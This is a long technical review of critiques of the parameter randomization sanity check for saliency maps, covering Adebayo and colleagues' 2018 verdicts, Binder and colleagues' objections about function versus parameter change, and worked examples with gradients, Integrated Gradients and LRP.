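# Critiques of Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps

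## The parameter randomization test and the verdicts drawn from it

The parameter randomization test checks saliency maps, the heatmaps that researchers use to show which parts of an input mattered to a neural network's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test. Researchers replace the network's learned weights with random ones, compute the map again, and see whether it has changed. If it looks the same, the map can hardly reflect what the network learned. On that reasoning, some widely used methods passed and others failed, and researchers have since used the test to choose methods and to discard them. Critics mostly accept the reasoning but dispute how far it applies.

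### What an attribution map is

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Its weights (or parameters), learned in training, set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. An image classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each input feature, usually a pixel, by how much it mattered to one of those outputs. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual display, which uses red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it. A map is faithful if it correctly shows which input features the given model's output depends on.

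Dozens of methods produce saliency maps, and they disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Nobody has a correct map to compare them with. When a map highlights something odd, the method may be at fault, or the network may really be using it.

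The simplest method is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. Near a given image, a linear function approximates a deep network's class score, and the function's weights are the derivatives of that score with respect to the pixels. The gradient map shows those derivatives, often as absolute values.

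Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) presents the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. A pixel with a value of zero therefore scores zero regardless of the network.

Integrated gradients (IG) repairs a defect of the plain gradient, which vanishes wherever the output has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a neutral baseline input b, typically a black image, and average the gradient along the straight line from b to the real input x:

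IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

Here S is the output and i is the index of a feature. Their example is a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, as if x had no effect on the output, while IG with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 1. In general, the IG scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

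*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation (GBP), which changes how the gradient travels back through the network. Many networks use ReLUs, units that let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary gradient stops at any ReLU that output zero for the image. GBP also sets the backward signal to zero at any ReLU where that signal is negative. The result is not a true gradient, but it gives much sharper pictures.

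Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarse map because it works at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of low-resolution grids (14 × 14 in some standard classifiers), each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. The method weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over it, adds the weighted grids together and keeps the positive part. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the GBP map.

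Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the input pixels. In the basic rule from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), a neuron k with relevance Rₖ passes each of its input neurons i the portion Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ, where a is a neuron's activation and w is the weight of its connection to k. This repeats layer by layer down to the pixels, keeping the total relevance constant. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, so the name covers a family of methods. Ancona and colleagues proved that one member, ε-LRP, which the 2018 experiments also included, reduces to gradient × input when ReLUs are the network's only nonlinearities.

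### How the test runs

The test compares a method's maps before and after some of a trained network's weights are re-initialized, meaning replaced with random values as if training had never happened. Researchers compute the map for the same image and class on both versions of the network, measure how similar the two maps are, and average the similarity over many images. Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

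The order in which layers are randomized matters. Top-down, or cascading, randomization starts at the output layer and moves down one layer at a time until every weight is random. This gives a curve of similarity against depth, and for most of that curve the layers nearest the image still have their trained weights. Independent randomization randomizes one layer at a time while all the others keep their trained weights. The 2018 paper also randomized all the weights at once and, in an appendix, ran the cascade in reverse, from the bottom layer up. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, lists complete, layer-by-layer, top-down and bottom-up randomization as the most common forms of the test.

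"How alike" needs a number, and Adebayo and colleagues used four. The Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels: 1 means the same order, 0 no relation. They computed it once on the maps as they stood and once on absolute values, which count a pixel that argues strongly for the class the same as one that argues strongly against it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from work on image quality and compares the maps patch by patch. For patches with means m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c,

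SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + k₁)/(m₁² + m₂² + k₁) × (2c + k₂)/(v₁ + v₂ + k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are small constants. The last score uses histograms of gradients (HOG). It divides each map into cells, records which way the edges run in each cell, and correlates the two records; these gradients are changes in the map's brightness and have nothing to do with the network's derivatives. On all four scores lower counts as better, and a calibration with random masks put unrelated maps close to zero.

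Whether a method appears to pass the test can depend on the similarity score used. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which proposes an image classifier with built-in explanations, compares maps from before and after full randomization on 28 images. For the new method, the cosine similarity, which treats each map as one long vector and measures the angle between the two, was 0.963, which looks like a clear fail. But the same maps had a rank correlation of −0.163, and their top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, where chance gives about 0.10. Those two scores look like a clear pass. Smoothness raises the cosine similarity of maps regardless of what they highlight.

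### The 2018 verdicts

In their main experiment, Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 blocks, starting from the top. They repeated the test on two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The small networks had learned a lot that randomization could remove, since they classified 99.2% and 98.7% of MNIST test digits correctly.

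The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test, but GBP and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change in any architecture or dataset tried, however much of the network was randomized. In one example, the team made GBP maps from a network trained to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray and from the same architecture with completely random weights. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist who saw either one could not tell whether the network had been trained.

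IG and gradient × input gave intermediate results. On a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline stayed visible in both maps after several blocks were randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Mostly the same pixels still stood out, but their signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, matched the original ones no better than chance.

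*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper published earlier that year by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), had made the stronger claim that random networks give explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained ones. They had measured this by rank correlation on 200 images per dataset. In a short reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) explained the similarity for IG, which they had helped to invent. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, IG gives each of these pixels exactly zero whatever the weights, and the many shared zeros push the rank correlation of absolute values towards 1. When they left the black pixels out, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random, roughly what one gets by multiplying the same image by two unrelated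 random vectors. When they kept the signs, it dropped to 0.

The full paper incorporated this point by reporting both versions of the rank correlation. It still maintained that an analyst who views the maps as bright and dark, the way most software draws them, could mistake the output of a random network for a real explanation. That seems right, but it is a finding about displays and viewers at least as much as about IG, whose attribution values had changed a great deal.

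Grad-CAM's pass is also less clear-cut than the summary suggests. In the Inception experiment, its SSIM scores were at the top of the range, along with those of GBP and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold and based their verdicts on the curves and the images together.

### What a fail was supposed to show

The argument behind the verdicts is about invariances. An invariance of a method, in the usage of Adebayo and colleagues, is any change to the model or the data that leaves the method's output as it was. Every method has some. Their rule is that if a method has an invariance incompatible with the requirements of a task, one can safely reject the method for that task. Debugging is their standing example: the fault in a broken model sits in its weights, so a map that stays put when the weights change cannot help to find it. (A companion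 test applies the same rule to training data, comparing maps from a network trained on true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.)

Read strictly, the paper claims only that a method can fail for a particular purpose. It even allows that maps that ignore the weights may still reflect the network's architecture, which could be enough for some tasks. It concludes by presenting the tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation of new methods "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

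Other passages are harsher about methods that fail the test. The abstract describes some methods as independent of the model, and the list of contributions describes those that fail as incapable of supporting tasks that require explanations faithful to the model. Most people who want a saliency map have such a task, so a rule for screening methods for particular purposes easily becomes a general disqualification.

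The test also measures less than the rule requires. A method is invariant to the parameters if its maps stay the same across all settings of them, but the experiment shows only that maps stayed similar, by some score, for certain random draws and certain images. Inferring invariance from this result requires assuming that nothing else could have kept the maps similar. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) reject this assumption in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, arguing that a method can fail the test for reasons other than invariance to the parameters.

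### Four claims under one name

People who cite the test may have any of four claims in mind:

1. A good method's maps must depend on the network's weights somehow.
2. A good method's maps must change under every randomization of the weights.
3. A method that passes gives good explanations.
4. A lower similarity score marks a better method.

Researchers largely agree that saliency maps must depend on the network's weights in some way. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), which proposes repairs to the test, attributes the test's standing in the field to this principle, and Binder and colleagues explicitly say they do not question it. An edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, illustrates why the principle matters. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with real saliency maps and found a striking resemblance, especially to GBP.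 The filter does not use the network, so its output cannot explain the network's answer.

The fail verdicts depend on a stronger assumption, that a correct map must change whenever weights are randomized, even if only in the top few layers. This holds for a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ because its gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. For a deep network with half its layers intact, it is much less obvious that a correct map must change, or by how much.

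The rule about invariances can only eliminate methods, so passing the test does not certify one. Some papers still treat a pass as certification. *SUNY* (2023) introduces the test as a way to validate whether a method "can be considered as a reliable explanation", and reports a pass after showing that the maps for one example image change as the layers of a VGG16 classifier are randomized. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), on models of the Earth system, uses a more careful procedure. It randomizes all weights at once with five different seeds, and also compares the maps with the raw input, which would expose a method that merely copies the input. But it too concludes from gradient × input's good results under randomization that the method is "a good explanation technique for fast input attributions".

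*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) goes further and uses the scores to compare methods. It randomizes the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16 and treats lower similarity as evidence of stronger dependence on the learned parameters. One of its own methods, SplitLRP, does badly by this measure, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of about 1.00. The paper acknowledges the objections to top-down randomization and calls the test a complementary diagnostic, but it still compares scores across methods. Binder and colleagues argue that the scores should serve only as binary evidence of whether randomization affects a method's maps, and that they cannot show which of two passing methods is better.

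## Changing the parameters is not the same as changing the output

Many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and a large change in some weights can leave that function almost unchanged. The parameter randomization test randomizes the weights and compares the saliency maps from before and after, without checking how much the function changed. Binder and colleagues argue that a method can therefore get a bad score only because the function barely changed.

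### Parameters, function and faithfulness

A method is sensitive to the parameters if its maps change when the weights do. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that researchers want from explanations, defines this sensitivity in terms of the randomization test and says the explanation should ideally change a lot.

A method is sensitive to the function if its maps change when the function changes and stay the same when it does not. Sundararajan and colleagues made the second condition an axiom, Implementation Invariance. It requires identical attributions for functionally equivalent networks, which are networks that give equal outputs for every input. They reason that attribution means assigning credit or blame for the output to the input features, and that this definition does not involve how the network computes the output.

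Faithfulness, or how correctly a map shows what the output depends on, concerns one network at a time. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restricts its formal account of faithfulness measures to those that hold the model fixed and compare its responses to different inputs. One such measure is infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). When a perturbation I is subtracted from an input x, a map Φ implies that the output will fall by I·Φ, while the actual fall is f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two.

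Papers on the test often conflate these properties. Adebayo and colleagues define a model as a function from inputs to class scores, but their test changes the model's parameters. If the maps stay similar, they conclude that the method is insensitive to "properties of the model". *Unifying VXAI* classifies the test as a measure of fidelity, its term for faithfulness.

### The conflation argument

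Binder and colleagues accept that changing the parameters should change the map, but they describe this as a chain. The new parameters change the network's behaviour, and the new behaviour changes the explanation. Their objection concerns the middle link:

1. A faithful map depends on the weights only through the function. If the function barely changes around an image, the map should barely change.
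2. Randomization changes the function by an amount that varies with the network, the layer and the image. The test does not measure that amount.
3. The similarity score therefore mixes the method's response to the function with the size of the change in the function.

The first premise follows from a definition like infidelity. Let f be the trained network and g the randomized one, and suppose that each network's map predicts the effect of a perturbation I with an error of at most ε. Write Δf for f(x) − f(x − I), and Δg likewise. Then

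|I·Φ_f − I·Φ_g| ≤ |Δf − Δg| + 2ε

If the two networks respond in almost the same way to every perturbation, two accurate maps cannot differ by much. A method whose maps differ a lot must be inaccurate for at least one of the networks, yet it would score better on the test. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* proves a related result for changes to the input. When an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its worst-case infidelity is at least the difference between the two sensitivities.

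Also measuring the change in the output would help separate the two influences on the score. *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) bases a criterion on the alignment between explanation and model.

### A change to every weight that changes nothing

A simple example is a network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁·x). With w₁ = (1, −2), w₂ = 4 and the input x = (3, 1), w₁·x = 1 and the output is 4. The gradient is w₂w₁ = (4, −8), and gradient × input is (12, −8), whose entries sum to the output.

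Doubling w₁ to (2, −4) and halving w₂ to 2 changes every weight, but ReLU(2t) = 2·ReLU(t), so the two changes cancel at every input. The output is still 4 and both maps are unchanged. A similarity of 1 is the correct result, because a method whose map changed would be responding to a difference in weights that has no effect on any output.

*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) states the general rule for a single neuron, which holds for any positive factor. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists other changes that preserve the function: reordering the neurons within a layer, adding neurons whose outgoing weights are zero, and duplicating a neuron while halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

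It also lists altering the first layer's weights in directions in which the data never vary, which preserves the outputs only on the data at hand. If a pixel is black, with value zero, in every image, the weights attached to it can take any value without affecting those outputs. Gradient × input assigns the pixel zero whatever the weights are, but the plain gradient changes with them because it measures how the output would respond if the pixel's value changed. Which map is right depends on whether the explanation should cover images that never occur.

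Implementation Invariance and the randomization test can conflict. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LRP violates the axiom, which would mean that unimportant details of a network could influence LRP's maps. Extra dependence on such details would tend to improve a method's score on the randomization test. The example above does not show LRP violating the axiom, because LRP's basic rule uses products of activations and weights, which rescaling does not change. *Unifying VXAI* also describes an opposite test, in which the model's behaviour stays the same by design and any change in the explanation counts as a fault.

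Randomizing the weights will almost never produce a network exactly equivalent to the original, so the example refutes only the general rule that a correct map must change whenever the weights do. Whether the objection matters in practice depends on how often randomization leaves the network's function nearly unchanged.

One could also reject the first premise and hold that a map should describe the internal calculation. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) comes close to this view. It rewrites gradients and a family of LRP rules as random walks from the output back to the input, and measures how far randomization shifts the distribution over paths. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, one LRP map kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original after most of the weights were randomized, the highest of any method compared. Yet the distribution over paths had moved about as far from the original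 as the distributions of two independently randomized networks are from each other. The paper still counts the map's result as a failure, arguing that an insensitive map is not fit for debugging even if the calculation behind it is sensitive.

Path distances cannot replace the missing measurement of the function, though. In one of the paper's two versions, each step of a path goes from a neuron to one of its inputs, with probability proportional to the size of the connecting weight. Rescaling hidden neurons then changes the path probabilities without changing any output.

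### When randomization reaches only part of the function

Suppose a network's output is a sum, f = A + B, and randomization affects only A. Let the attributions for B be (3, 0, 1) over three input features, and let those for A change from (0.5, −0.5, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The map for A alone reverses, so its correlation with the original is −1. The map for the whole network changes from (3.5, −0.5, 1) to (2.5, 0.5, 1), and the correlation between these is about 0.99. The features also keep the same order, so the rank correlation is exactly 1.

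A method that produced these maps would appear to fail the test, even though the maps fully show the change in A. To score well, the method would have to omit B, which makes up most of the map, or obscure it with noise.

Residual networks, or ResNets, come close to this example. They consist of blocks that turn an input h into h + F(h), where F(h) is a correction. A skip connection carries h past the layers that compute F, so randomizing one of those layers does not change h.

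Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34 and, for three ImageNet photographs, plotted all 1,000 class logits before and after. The logits stayed clearly correlated. They then randomized the second convolution in the network's last block and computed LRP maps for the true class. Because LRP passes relevance back along individual connections, they could split each map by path. The relevance that came through the randomized weights changed strongly, but it was weaker than the relevance from the skip connection, which was practically unchanged, so the map as a whole barely changed.

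The logits and the maps support each other, but neither would be enough alone to show that the two networks depend on the same pixels. Their outputs could be correlated even if they depended on different pixels, just as f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂ agree at the input (1, 1) but depend on different features. The split maps indicate which pixels matter, but they are computed with LRP, one of the methods in dispute. Covering parts of the images and recording how each network's logits change would test the same claim without LRP.

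Binder and colleagues also give a more general argument that does not rely on LRP. Take a network made of a feature extractor, a block with a skip connection and a few top layers, and replace the top layers with a linear approximation that holds near the image. A linear function of a sum is a sum of two terms, so the simplified network, or surrogate, is

f̂(x; θ) = A(x; θ) + B(x)

where θ stands for the randomized weights, A is what arrives through them, and B is what arrives through the skip connection. If the explanation method is also linear, in the sense that its map for a sum of functions is the sum of their maps, then its map splits in the same way. The share that belongs to B is identical before and after. On this argument, a faithful method cannot reach the best possible score when one such layer is random, and attempts to score higher would make the explanation worse.

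The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the explanation method is linear. This holds for the gradient and IG, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. It fails for Grad-CAM, which discards the negative part of its map, and for gradient maps in absolute values. The second is that the same linear approximation holds before and after randomization, for all the input changes that matter to the explanation. New values from A can switch ReLUs above the block on or off, which changes B's contribution too. This requirement was mild in the ResNet-34 experiment, because only normalization, one ReLU, an averaging step and the final linear layer follow the randomized convolution. It is much harder to meet for a layer near the image, with many ReLU layers above it.

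### A low similarity that came from the model

The unmeasured change in the function can also make a score look better. LIME and KernelSHAP explain a network's prediction without using its internals. They divide the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), cover random subsets of them, record the output each time, and fit a simple model that gives each superpixel an importance score.

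*Playing the Network Backward* includes both methods in a randomization test on 565 images and three networks, with 80 superpixels requested per image. On the fully randomized ResNet-50, both produced constant maps because the output no longer depended on the superpixels. Correlation with a constant map is undefined because it requires dividing by a variance of zero, so the paper sets the similarity to 0 by convention. Values near zero count as good in the results table, so these entries look like perfect scores. The paper flags them and excludes them when marking the best scores.

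Both methods correctly produced flat maps, since the network ignored the image regions. Any accurate method that works only from outputs would have received the same 0, so the score reflects the behavior of the ResNet-50. The network may have ignored the regions because the randomization left its normalization layers with their trained values, which no longer suited the activations they received.

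On VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, LIME and KernelSHAP had HOG similarities of about 0.86 or 0.87 after full randomization, with rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.26. The HOG values are high because both methods take their superpixels from the image itself, so the image's edges show up in any map that is not constant. Judged by HOG similarity alone, LIME would appear to pass on one network and fail badly on the other two.

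IG kept a HOG similarity of 0.42 on that ResNet-50. If the output hardly changed with the image, IG's attributions there were probably tiny, but the similarity scores would not show this because they compare the shapes of two maps, not the size of their values.

### The scale of the map and the choice of class

Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose IG gives (3, 0, 1) for the trained network and (0.003, 0, 0.001) for the randomized one. The totals are 4 and 0.004, so the class score, measured against the baseline, has fallen by a factor of 1,000. Dividing each map by its largest value turns both into (1, 0, 0.33), and their similarity is 1. Sundararajan and Taly observed that IG's totals on MNIST did shrink towards zero in this way. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling hides the total, but contend that this does not affect how people perceive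 the pictures. That answers the point about pictures, but the similarity scores still leave out the magnitude of the attributions.

Different methods produce values on different scales, so comparing them requires some rescaling. Binder and colleagues object to dividing by the maximum because it varies too much from map to map, so they divide by the root mean square instead. This makes comparisons steadier but also removes the total, and rank correlation ignores scale however the maps are normalized. Dividing both of a method's maps by the same constant, taken from the original map, would keep the collapse visible.

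The collapse would still depend on how researchers draw the random weights. For the small convolutional network, Adebayo and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.01, which can shrink signals from layer to layer. Binder and colleagues used a standard scheme that sizes the weights so that signals keep roughly the same strength through ReLU layers. A fall in the total may therefore reflect the size of the new weights as much as the loss of what the network had learned.

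Randomization also often changes which class scores highest. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), which evaluates explanations of a network that assigns climate data to decades, notes that perturbing the weights may alter the predicted decade. It states that an explanation is expected to change if either the model or the class being explained changes. If software always explains the top class, the maps may therefore differ because they explain different classes, as well as because the weights changed.

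A tiny change in a network's function can greatly change its saliency map. For example, if a network scores class 1 as 1.00·x₁ and class 2 as 0.99·x₂, the gradient map for the top class at input (1, 1) is (1, 0). Raising 0.99 to 1.01 hardly alters the network, but it makes class 2 the top class, so the map becomes (0, 1.01), which has a correlation of −1 with the original map.

Keeping the original class avoids this problem and is the better choice, because then only the network varies. Binder and colleagues compute their maps for the true class throughout. Once the output layer is random, the unit labelled "junco" has no more to do with juncos than any other unit, but it still responds to some pixels and not to others, so a map can be right or wrong about which pixels those are.

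### How far complete randomization answers the objection

Defenders of the test can point to its most basic form, complete randomization. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) applies the test to methods that explain a prediction with relevant training examples. It argues that a well-trained model and a randomly initialized one that predicts poorly have different inference processes, so their explanations should differ. Complete randomization greatly changes the function, so the second premise is much weaker here. The verdict on GBP still holds, because its maps looked the same for trained and completely random networks, and an unchanged function cannot explain that.

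The objection is strongest where only one layer is random. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) describes a method that explains the distance a network puts between two inputs, such as pictures of a bee and a fly. The method masks parts of an input many times and uses only the network's outputs, never its weights. When a single layer's weights were shuffled, the rank correlation with the original map ran from 0.10 to 0.92, depending on the layer. When layers were shuffled cumulatively from the top down, the correlation stayed between −0.24 and 0.28. The differences between single layers must therefore come from the network's outputs, apart from random variation in the masks and shuffles. Shuffling the layer with the 0.92 correlation evidently changed the outputs little.

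Complete randomization changes the function, but faithful maps of the original and randomized functions need not be unrelated. For example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are different functions, but their absolute-value gradient maps are identical. Papers also differ in what they count as complete randomization. Adebayo and colleagues re-initialized Inception's normalization variables along with its weights. *Playing the Network Backward* kept the trained normalization layers in ResNet-50, and in ViT-B/16 it also kept the trained projections that determine which image patches exchange information.

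The top-down cascade lies between these cases. It first randomizes the output layer, which both the skip connections and the weighted paths run through. The logits therefore change at once, and the additive argument no longer explains why maps stay similar. Many maps still keep much of their structure. Binder and colleagues attribute this to the layers below, where the trained weights still filter out the same parts of the image.

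## What stays the same when upper layers are randomized

For most of a top-down cascade, the layers nearest the image keep their trained weights. At these steps the network has the form g(φ(x), θ), where φ is the untouched lower layers, g is the layers above them, and θ is the random weights in g. All information about the image x reaches g through φ, which is the same before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues argue that faithful maps must therefore stay similar to some degree, in networks with or without skip connections.

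### Pixels that the lower layers ignore

If φ's output does not depend on a certain pixel, then g's output cannot depend on it either, whatever θ is. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a score of zero for both the trained and the randomized network. Several common methods do so. IG multiplies by a derivative, which is zero here, and LRP sends relevance mostly along connections with non-zero weights. Shapley values, a scheme from game theory that credits each feature with its average effect when it joins a set of others, are zero for a feature that has no effect.

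By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole network with respect to the pixels is Jᵀv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ's outputs with respect to the pixels, and v is the gradient of g with respect to φ's outputs. Randomizing g changes v but not J. Take a three-pixel image with x₁ larger than x₂, and let φ have the single output ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Then J is the one row (1, −1, 0), and every gradient map is a multiple of it. A new g can change the map's sign or size, but its absolute values, once rescaled, are the same whenever v is nonzero. A real φ has thousands of outputs, so v can combine the rows of J in many ways, and the resulting maps may have little in common except that they are zero at any pixel where every row of J is zero.

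A pixel is seldom completely irrelevant to a trained network's output, and Binder and colleagues conclude only that its relevance should be small. This weaker claim requires that g not amplify small changes too much, even after randomization. If changing the pixel moves φ's output by at most δ, and g multiplies any change in its input by at most C, then the network's output moves by at most Cδ. But C depends on θ, so a random g could amplify a faint response that the trained g suppressed. A faithful map would then show the pixel becoming more important.

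The argument also applies only to the pixels φ ignores, where two faithful maps should agree. It doesn't establish how scores should be distributed among the other pixels, because a trained g may disregard things that φ responds to, such as background texture, and a random g has no reason to disregard the same things.

### The VGG-16 experiment

Binder and colleagues looked for the effect in VGG-16, which has no skip connections. They kept the trained weights from the input up to layer 12 and re-initialized everything above with five different random seeds. For three photographs, they made LRP maps of the logits for tench (a fish), golf ball and church, using the trained network and each of the five randomized networks.

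Much of the structure survived in all of them. In the tench photograph, the face, the hat, the outline of the fish and the contours of the fingers still had clearly positive or negative scores after randomization, as did the flagstick, the ball and the hole on the golf course. The surface of the lake, the skin and the grass scored low both before and after. The team also made a map at layer 12 itself by explaining the sum of φ's activations, which involves none of the layers above. The lake, the grass and other uniform surfaces already scored low there, as one would expect if φ had filtered them out.

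This is suggestive, but it is based on three photographs compared by eye. It also uses LRP throughout, and critics of LRP explain the similarity differently. They argue that some of its rules lose information from the upper layers, so the maps would look alike however much g had changed. Covering the lake and measuring how much the randomized networks' logits change would help decide between the two explanations.

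Adebayo and colleagues had split the network in much the same way in their 2018 workshop paper. They conjectured that a map is roughly a function of the lower layers' output alone, and that this was why the methods they tested were insensitive to the parameters. Both groups therefore think the lower layers dominate the maps. Adebayo and colleagues consider this a defect of the methods, but Binder and colleagues see it as a fact about the network that a good method should reflect.

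The disagreement is about the pixels that φ does respond to. If the similarity only reflects the network, the scores of those pixels should still change as g starts to use φ's features differently. In the 2018 experiments, the gradient and GBP used the same φ at every step, but only the gradient's maps changed. Some property of GBP or of the gradient, whose maps are noisy, must explain that difference.

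### Why large activations tend to keep their influence

Most pixels affect φ without being decisive, so Binder and colleagues add a quantitative argument, Theorem 2. It concerns one neuron just above φ, which sums the activations from φ, each multiplied by a random weight. The theorem compares a set X_L of large activations with a set X_S of small ones, where all are non-negative (as they are after a ReLU) and every large one is at least K times every small one. It addresses how often the small activations together contribute more to the sum than the large ones.

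Call the two contributions L = Σwₗxₗ and S = Σwₛxₛ, and draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². A weighted sum of normal variables is itself normal, so L has mean 0 and variance σ²Σxₗ², while S has mean 0 and variance σ²Σxₛ². The ratio S/L of two such variables follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Its scale is the ratio of the two standard deviations,

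r = √(Σxₛ² / Σxₗ²)

and the chance that it exceeds 1 is 1/2 − arctan(1/r)/π. No small activation is larger than 1/K times the smallest large one, so r is at most γ/K, where γ = √(|X_S|/|X_L|) and the bars count the members of each set. A smaller r makes the chance smaller, which gives

P(S ≥ L, given L > 0) ≤ 1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π

Binder and colleagues state the result as an equality, but they prove only an upper bound, which holds if the large set's sum is positive.

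Suppose there are nine small activations for every large one, so that γ = 3. If the large ones are ten times as big (K = 10), the small ones outweigh them at most about 9% of the time. At K = 100 the figure is about 1%. At K = 2 it is 31%, higher than the 25% for two sets of equal number and size, because nine activations of size 1 have a sum of squares of 9, while one activation of size 2 has only 4. The theorem therefore supports the argument only where K is well above γ, that is, where a few activations are much larger than the rest.

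The numbers are also too favorable because they cover only cases where L > 0. A neuron can switch on when L is negative if S is positive and larger in magnitude. If we count every case in which the neuron switches on, and assume no bias term and equal activations within each set, the small set contributes more with exactly twice the probability above, about 19% at K = 10 and 63% at K = 2.

The result is more favourable for average contributions, which correspond to how bright a region of a map looks per pixel. Binder and colleagues show that γ then becomes its reciprocal, √(|X_L|/|X_S|). With nine small activations for each large one, the average small contribution exceeds the average large one at most about 1% of the time at K = 10, and 5% at K = 2.

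The values of K and γ depend on the network. In a supplement, Binder and colleagues measured the activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In each layer they compared the top 5, 10 or 15% of activations with the bottom 10 to 50%. For example, comparing the top tenth with the bottom half gives γ = √5. If the 90th percentile is then ten times the median, the bound is 7%.

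They plot their results and describe the probabilities as rather low. In two ResNet-50 layers, the probabilities are almost zero because so many activations there are zero or close to it. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations are zero. EfficientNet-B0 fits the theorem less well because its activation function can produce negative values.

These estimates leave out the middle of the distribution. Comparing the top tenth of activations with the bottom half, for example, omits the 40% in between, which a neuron also adds in. The estimates also pool activations from the whole image, whereas a convolutional neuron receives only a small patch of the layer below. Activations from a bird and from the sky behind it mostly feed different neurons, so a theorem about one neuron can't be used to compare them.

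A short calculation extends the idea to whole layers. If a neuron has n inputs and weights with variance 2/n, the usual choice for ReLU networks, the variance of its weighted sum is 2/n times the sum of the squared activations in its input patch. ReLU halves the mean square, so the neuron's expected squared activation equals the average squared activation in the patch. A random convolutional layer therefore blurs the pattern of strong and weak regions but does not erase it. This calculation ignores biases, pooling and normalization, and the fully connected layers at the top of VGG-16 mix all regions together, but it suggests why the structure that φ creates could survive several random layers.

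### From activations to maps

Theorem 2 covers only activations in the forward pass. Binder and colleagues use a monotonicity property to connect these activations to saliency maps. Suppose two inputs feed only one neuron, which has positive relevance, and both contribute positively. The input with the larger contribution should then get a score at least as large in absolute value.

They prove this for three methods. Gradient × input multiplies both inputs' contributions by the same factor, so their order stays the same. LRP-β, a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, divides the positive relevance in proportion to the positive contributions. For Shapley values, adding the larger contribution to any set of other inputs raises the neuron's output at least as much as adding the smaller one, as long as the activation function never decreases.

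The plain gradient lacks the property. If the activations are (10, 1) and the weights are (0.2, 1), the contributions are 2 and 1, but the gradient scores are 0.2 and 1, which reverses the order. GBP gives the same two scores because it also passes back weights without multiplying them by activations. The proof therefore does not cover GBP's maps, though they may be consistent with the result, as Binder and colleagues describe them.

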